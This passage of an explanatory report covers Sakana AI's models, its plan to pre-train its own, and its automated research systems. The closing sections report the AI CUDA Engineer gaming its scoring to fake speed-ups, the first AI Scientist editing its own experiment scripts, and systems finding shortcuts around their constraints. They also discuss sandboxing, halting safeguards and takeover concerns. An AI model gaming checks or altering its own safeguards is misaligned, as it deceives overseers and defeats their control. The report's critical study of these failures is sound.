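The top three models all came from large American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), even on questions about Japanese law and accounting. These companies do not publish their models' sizes, but among the nine open models, the score rose with the number of parameters, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Few wrong answers came from arithmetic, and most came from gaps in knowledge of Japanese rules, which a larger model has more room to store.

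Larger models did not always score higher. DeepSeek's model beat three others with about twice as many parameters, and further training helped Kimi K3.1 Pro score 3.5 points more than its predecessor of the same size. Tools helped the weaker models most and narrowed the gap between the best closed model and the best open one from 12.4 points to 4.4. A small model that can look things up may therefore be good enough for many jobs. Sakana AI did not include Fugu in the test, though doing so would have allowed a direct comparison between orchestration and the strongest single models.

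Namazu Small, which the company announced a week later, fits the same pattern. Sakana AI took the pre-trained version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30 billion parameters, trained it further on more text and then did its own post-training. Across 25 benchmarks, the result had a higher average than Nvidia's finished Nano and also than Nemotron 3 Super, which is four times the size. The average hides a large difference between kinds of task:

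| Test | Nano, 30 billion | Super, 120 billion | Namazu Small, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 29.3 | 36.1 | 73.5 |
| LLM-jp LongBench (long Japanese documents) | 67.0 | 60.0 | 86.0 |
| Japanese SimpleQA (facts from memory) | 9.2 | 24.9 | 8.0 |
| Average of the eight knowledge tests | 47.6 | 57.8 | 53.2 |

Sakana AI's training greatly improved how the model finds and uses information. It improved the model's knowledge much less, and the larger model remained ahead in that area.

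Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ha's co-author on *World Models*, also acknowledged the importance of scale. He joined Sakana AI as chief scientific advisor in September 2026 to guide its work on self-improving AI and robots. In his symposium keynote, he traced pre-training and an early form of the transformer to papers he published in 1991. He said that deep learning did not work well then, and that the techniques of that time now run on phones because computing has become about ten million times cheaper. By his account, a small group with few resources developed the ideas, but they had little practical use until computing power became abundant.

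### Sawara and Japan's AI sovereignty

At the symposium, Ha announced that Sakana AI would start pre-training its own models. He said Japan's AI sovereignty, its ability to develop and use AI without relying on foreign companies, depends on three abilities: building the technology from scratch (pre-training), fitting models to Japanese values (post-training), and combining Japan's models with the best from elsewhere (orchestration). The company already had Namazu for post-training and Fugu for orchestration.

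The new series is provisionally named Sawara. Akiba, now chief scientist, said pre-training of a small model would begin in December 2026 and the company would release the model's weights in spring 2027 if all went well. A larger model is to follow. Both are for work as agents, such as writing code, using tools and carrying out long tasks. Sawara will support the company's products and its research on AI that improves AI, an approach that The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms* describes as an alternative to training ever-larger models.

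This is a change of policy. When it announced its 2025 funding round, the company compared training another large foundation model from scratch to "reinventing the wheel" and said that Japan should concentrate on post-training. Akiba says that data, software and training recipes are now easier to get, so building a model costs less, and that a specialised model can sometimes beat a general one. Full control over the training also lets researchers study and alter every step, which is impossible with a model that someone else pre-trained. The new defence business probably adds to the appeal, since the company argues that Japan needs to develop, own and operate more of its critical defence technology at home.

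Ha still believes in constraint, since he rejects a race to build the largest model. His argument about depreciation is harder to fit with the new plan. Merging and orchestration let Sakana AI replace other companies' models as they lost value, but with Sawara it will own a depreciating model itself. The best defence is that the skill of making the model will stay useful even if the model goes out of date.

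In considering whether a small laboratory can compete, Akiba described progress as the product of computing power and research efficiency, meaning how much a team learns from each experiment. He cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing, with much of the rest going on trial and error. Choosing experiments well can therefore save a lot of computing. But by the same formula, a laboratory with a hundredth of a rival's computing power would have to be a hundred times as efficient to keep up, and the rival can hire good researchers too.

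The release of Sawara Small will be a fairly clean test of Ha's argument, provided Sakana AI publishes how much computing it used, including for failed experiments. If he is right, the model will match others of its size that took much more computing to develop, on benchmarks that Sakana AI did not choose. The hardest questions would be those the model must answer from memory, where Namazu Small gained least. The most informative comparison would be with a Namazu model of the same size, built by the same team on another developer's pre-trained model. If Sawara does no better than that, Japan may still want it for reasons of sovereignty, but the company's earlier advice to concentrate on post-training will have been more economical.

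## Automated research at Sakana AI, its results and its risks

Under Akiba's formula, a laboratory with little computing power can keep up only by learning more from each experiment. Ha wants AI to do much of that work. According to Sakana AI, he said at the October symposium that the company's own language models and world models would work together on hard tasks, and that an automated researcher would refine the models in a self-improvement loop.

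The idea is a form of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves the process of building AI, so that each gain helps produce the next. Jürgen Schmidhuber defined RSI more strictly in his keynote, saying that the system must learn, improve how it learns, improve how it makes those improvements, and so on. The company argues that a small laboratory can compete this way if its system needs few attempts to find each improvement.

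### How The AI Scientist works

The company's best-known automated researcher is The AI Scientist, a program that uses existing language models to do machine-learning research. In the first version, a user supplied a broad research direction and a template, a small working program that trained a model. *The AI Scientist* (2024) puts the cost at about $15 a paper. The system produced hundreds of papers in a week, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

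In March 2026 the journal Nature published an account of the system, with Ha as one of the eight authors. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe a newer version that needs no template. The work has four steps:

1. The language model builds up an archive of ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan for testing it. It searches the web and a database of papers, and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
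2. It writes code and runs experiments. With a template, it follows the plan in order. Without one, it searches a tree of possible programs in four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. The best program from each stage becomes the starting point for the next.
3. It fills in a blank conference paper section by section, using its notes and graphs. It looks for related work over 20 rounds and writes a justification for each citation.
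4. The Automated Reviewer, also built on a language model, writes five reviews and then weighs them to accept or reject the paper.

The tree search resembles the neuroevolution in Ha's earlier work, except that a language model proposes the changes. The volleyball program made them at random.

Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with the actual ones at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The human figures in the table come from a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, that measured how much reviewers agree with each other. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

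| | Human reviewers | Automated, papers up to 2024 | Automated, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |

The 2025 papers are the cleaner test because the model could not have seen those decisions in training. On these papers, the program matched the humans' balanced accuracy but made the opposite kind of error. The humans rejected about half of the papers that the other panel accepted, while the program accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected.

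This matters because the Automated Reviewer's scores are also the evidence that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models and more computing power. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly, but given one accepted and one rejected paper from 2025, the program would score the accepted one higher only about 65% of the time, no better than the human figure.

### The workshop test

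With the organisers' consent, the team also submitted three AI-written papers for human review at I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop that welcomed negative results. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below the threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw any AI-generated paper. Sakana AI called it the system's "First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication" in a headline, although it never appeared at the workshop.

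Workshops are side events with a lower bar for acceptance than the conference itself. This one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team itself judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a version of the same paper posted in June, calls the result the first of its kind, while the text in Nature calls it only "an example".

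People also chose the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit them, so the success rate of one in three reflects human selection. Lu and colleagues say that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but deciding which results deserve more work is a large part of research.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

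The AI Scientist can study many topics in machine learning, while the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own code. Ha is not among its five authors, though three of them had positions at his company. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is an improvement, according to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues used tests instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

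The program started with one coding agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, it picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studied the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. If the resulting agent ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive with a test score. Weak agents could also become parents, which helped the search escape local optima. Scores fell twice in the line leading to the best agent.

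The tests were SWE-bench, a set of issues to fix in real software projects, and Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| Best agent evolved on SWE-bench | 50.0 | 28.9 |
| Best agent evolved on Polyglot | 24.5 | 30.7 |

The search added better editing tools and made the agent try a task several times and pick the best answer. These changes also helped when the agent used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, so some of what the search found was specific to the benchmark it used.

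Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the starting agent made every modification. Its progress soon levelled off, which is evidence that the improved agents were better at improving themselves. But the recursion was narrow, because the language model and the rules for choosing parents never changed. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees.

### The RSI Lab

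In June 2026 Sakana AI set up the RSI Lab to redesign AI development with AI. Sakana AI says the lab's researchers work directly with Ha. The plan has four phases. The lab first builds models designed to work as agents, then uses them in an AI Scientist. In the third phase, agents write, test and verify the code of their own underlying models, which the Darwin Gödel Machine did not do. In the fourth, access becomes wide, and countries and institutions build the systems they need without giant data centres.

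The company can point to some steps towards the third phase. In its 2024 project LLM-Squared, a language model invented a method for training language models on preferences. ShinkaEvolve, a 2025 system that evolves programs, found a better way to spread work among the parts of a model and solved a separate optimisation problem in only 150 attempts. In these cases AI improved a component of AI training, but people still chose the problem and decided what to do with the answer.

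Another example is ALE-Agent, which came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants, using $1,300 of computing. In its announcement, Sakana AI credited the win to "massive inference-time scaling", meaning a lot of computing while the agent works, but then to learning from failures, "not by burning more inference". The low bill supports the claim that such work can be cheap, but not that computing was unimportant.

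### The AI CUDA Engineer

A search of this kind depends on a sound measure of success. In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for speeding up kernels, the small programs that do an AI model's calculations on Nvidia chips. The claimed speed-ups turned out to rest on reward hacking, in which the system exploited a flaw in how its programs were scored.

A fair speed test has to check that the new program gives correct answers and finishes sooner. If the correctness check has a gap, a search for faster programs is likely to turn up ones that exploit it, because skipping work saves time. Ha's Doom agent had exploited its world model in much the same way, but in that case a run in the real game exposed the problem before he published.

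The company acknowledged the error. According to Sakana AI's list of posts, Ha gave an interview about the company's premature claim and the problem of AI cheating, and later in 2025 the company published a follow-up on building a more robust benchmark. This was the right correction, but it came late. A false success does more damage to automated research than a failed experiment, because the system may base its next round of work on the false result.

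### What independent tests found

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) report the most detailed outside test of The AI Scientist in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked the system to make film recommendations more energy-efficient, and gave it a template and two starting ideas. It added ten ideas and rated all twelve as new, though several were well known. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

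Some experiments that ran were also wrong. In one, the system was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one every time, and it did not rerun the method it was meant to beat. The reviewing program rejected all seven papers but missed their most serious flaws. It also rejected nine of ten papers written by people, including four that human reviewers had accepted.

Beel and colleagues were nonetheless impressed by the low price. Each paper cost about $6 in model fees and took 3.5 hours of human work, and they compared the papers' quality to that of work by an undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They tested the 2024 version with GPT-4o, a model from the same year, on one topic and one dataset. Sakana AI has since replaced that version, so the five failures in twelve are weak evidence about the current one, but Lu and colleagues still list naive ideas, faulty code and inaccurate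 citations among the newer system's common failures.

Other automated research systems have had similar trouble. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to produce a paper with their own system of six agents. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper for an experimental conference that required an AI as first author.

In August 2026, Nature's *AI isn’t ready to research itself* (2026) reported a harder test that did not involve Sakana's system. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, considers peer review an unreliable measure of quality, especially in AI research. According to a Chinese republication, Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), he and his colleagues took the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave them to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days and $3,000 of computing for each question.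 The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work, because they knew the subject better than a tired reviewer would.

The agent ran hundreds of experiments, noticed its own fabrications and did not exploit loopholes. But the authors gave it only 2 out of 6 for one paper and 1 out of 6 for the other. It committed to a hypothesis too early and did not go back when a method failed. It kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little, and it left much of its time and computing power unused. Kapoor concluded that full automation of open-ended research is a long way off.

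Some researchers replied that stricter instructions and checks around the model would fix part of this, and Kapoor's team is still improving the ones it uses. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have overtaken Claude Opus 4.8. Lu and colleagues expect many practical failures to disappear as models manage longer tasks, and cite an estimate that this length doubles every seven months. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

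Results are already much better where the goal is clear. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on automated researchers that looked for ways to correct ten known kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Starting from human ideas did not help. Such a task comes with a score, while Kapoor's agent had to judge whether a line of work was worth continuing. Ha's plan needs agents that can both improve a score and make that judgement, but a laboratory could gain a great deal from the first ability alone.

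### Small laboratories and large ones

Automation helps Sakana AI catch up with rivals that have more computing power only if it improves Sakana AI's research efficiency more than theirs. If it doubles everyone's efficiency, then by Akiba's formula those rivals keep their whole lead.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives some evidence of what a large laboratory gains from using AI in research. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR did not measure a small laboratory for comparison.

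The largest laboratories may well gain more from automated research. Automated researchers need computing power, so a company with more of it can run more of them and test more of their ideas. These laboratories can also use their best models before anyone else has access. Ha's own paper supports this, since The AI Scientist did better with stronger models and with more computing power for each paper it wrote.

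A small laboratory, however, can rent strong models and automate work that it could not afford to hire researchers to do. A method that needs 150 attempts where others need thousands would matter most to laboratories that can pay for only 150. But Sakana AI promises to publish openly, and rivals can copy such a method once it is public. The Decoder found no proof that self-improvement can offset the advantage of large data centres. Riethmüller expresses the same doubt in *AIs that program themselves* and notes that many AI companies are already experimenting with self-improvement.

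The evidence so far therefore favours the laboratories with the most computing power. The fourth phase's more modest aim, that countries could build systems suited to their own problems, is easier to defend because it does not require catching up with those laboratories. Sakana AI is also not relying only on self-improvement, and its Frontier Intelligence Group says that the next breakthrough may come from elsewhere.

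### Safety and control

In the Nature paper, Ha and his co-authors warn that automated research systems could overwhelm peer review with papers, inflate researchers' records, reuse ideas without credit, eliminate scientists' jobs, and run unethical or dangerous experiments. They obtained a university ethics board's approval for the workshop test and withdrew the successful paper to avoid setting a precedent before scientists had agreed on rules for disclosure and evaluation.

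The issue of Nature that contains the paper (volume 651, number 8107) also has an editorial on the limits of AI in research. *AI scientists are changing research*, reprinted by The Point, adds that young scientists may lose the tasks that teach them their trade. It also cites a finding that researchers who adopt AI become more productive but study fewer topics.

Control is a more direct concern with the Darwin Gödel Machine, because it changes its own code. Zhang and colleagues warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify unwanted behaviour and make the code too complex for people to understand. They ran the agents in isolated environments, called sandboxes, with time limits and a record of every change, and reported no harmful behaviour. They advised against using such agents outside a sandbox and recognised that better coding agents could help people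 write harmful software. The RSI Lab plans to apply its methods to cybersecurity, where the ability to find weaknesses can be used to patch them or attack them.

In the RSI Lab announcement, the company says its systems have drifted from the conditions they were designed for, passed benchmarks but failed in use, and found shortcuts around their constraints. It calls these failures "the central engineering problem" of self-improvement. It promises to publish negative results and build in verifiable safety mechanisms, but does not specify the mechanisms.

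Ha says little about catastrophic risk in either the Nature paper or his symposium speech. The paper's main text has one sentence on the need for research to keep open-ended AI safe and in line with human values, and in the speech he presents the self-improvement loop as a plan for Japan. Neither was an occasion to set out his views on catastrophic risk, so the little he says doesn't show what he thinks about it.

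Others are much more alarmed. Anthropic, which is also automating its research, has warned that self-improving AI could develop faster than institutions can react, and has raised the possibility of a global pause, as The Decoder reported. A physics professor quoted in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

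Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent AI under control.

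Christiano and Sakana AI describe the same behaviour, a system gaming its grading as the AI CUDA Engineer did. The company treats such cases as faults that better engineering can correct. For Christiano's fear to come true, a system would also need to be able to act on a large scale and get around the people trying to stop it. The AI CUDA Engineer did not demonstrate those abilities, but it is evidence that competent researchers can accept a false result from a system far weaker than the one the RSI Lab hopes to build.

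Ha's falling robot suggests that limits can prevent a shortcut, but they work only if the system cannot change them. *AI Finds A Way* describes how the first AI Scientist edited the scripts that ran its experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest a safeguard, a component that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of it. They leave this for future work, and the component would still have to be able to detect shortcuts.
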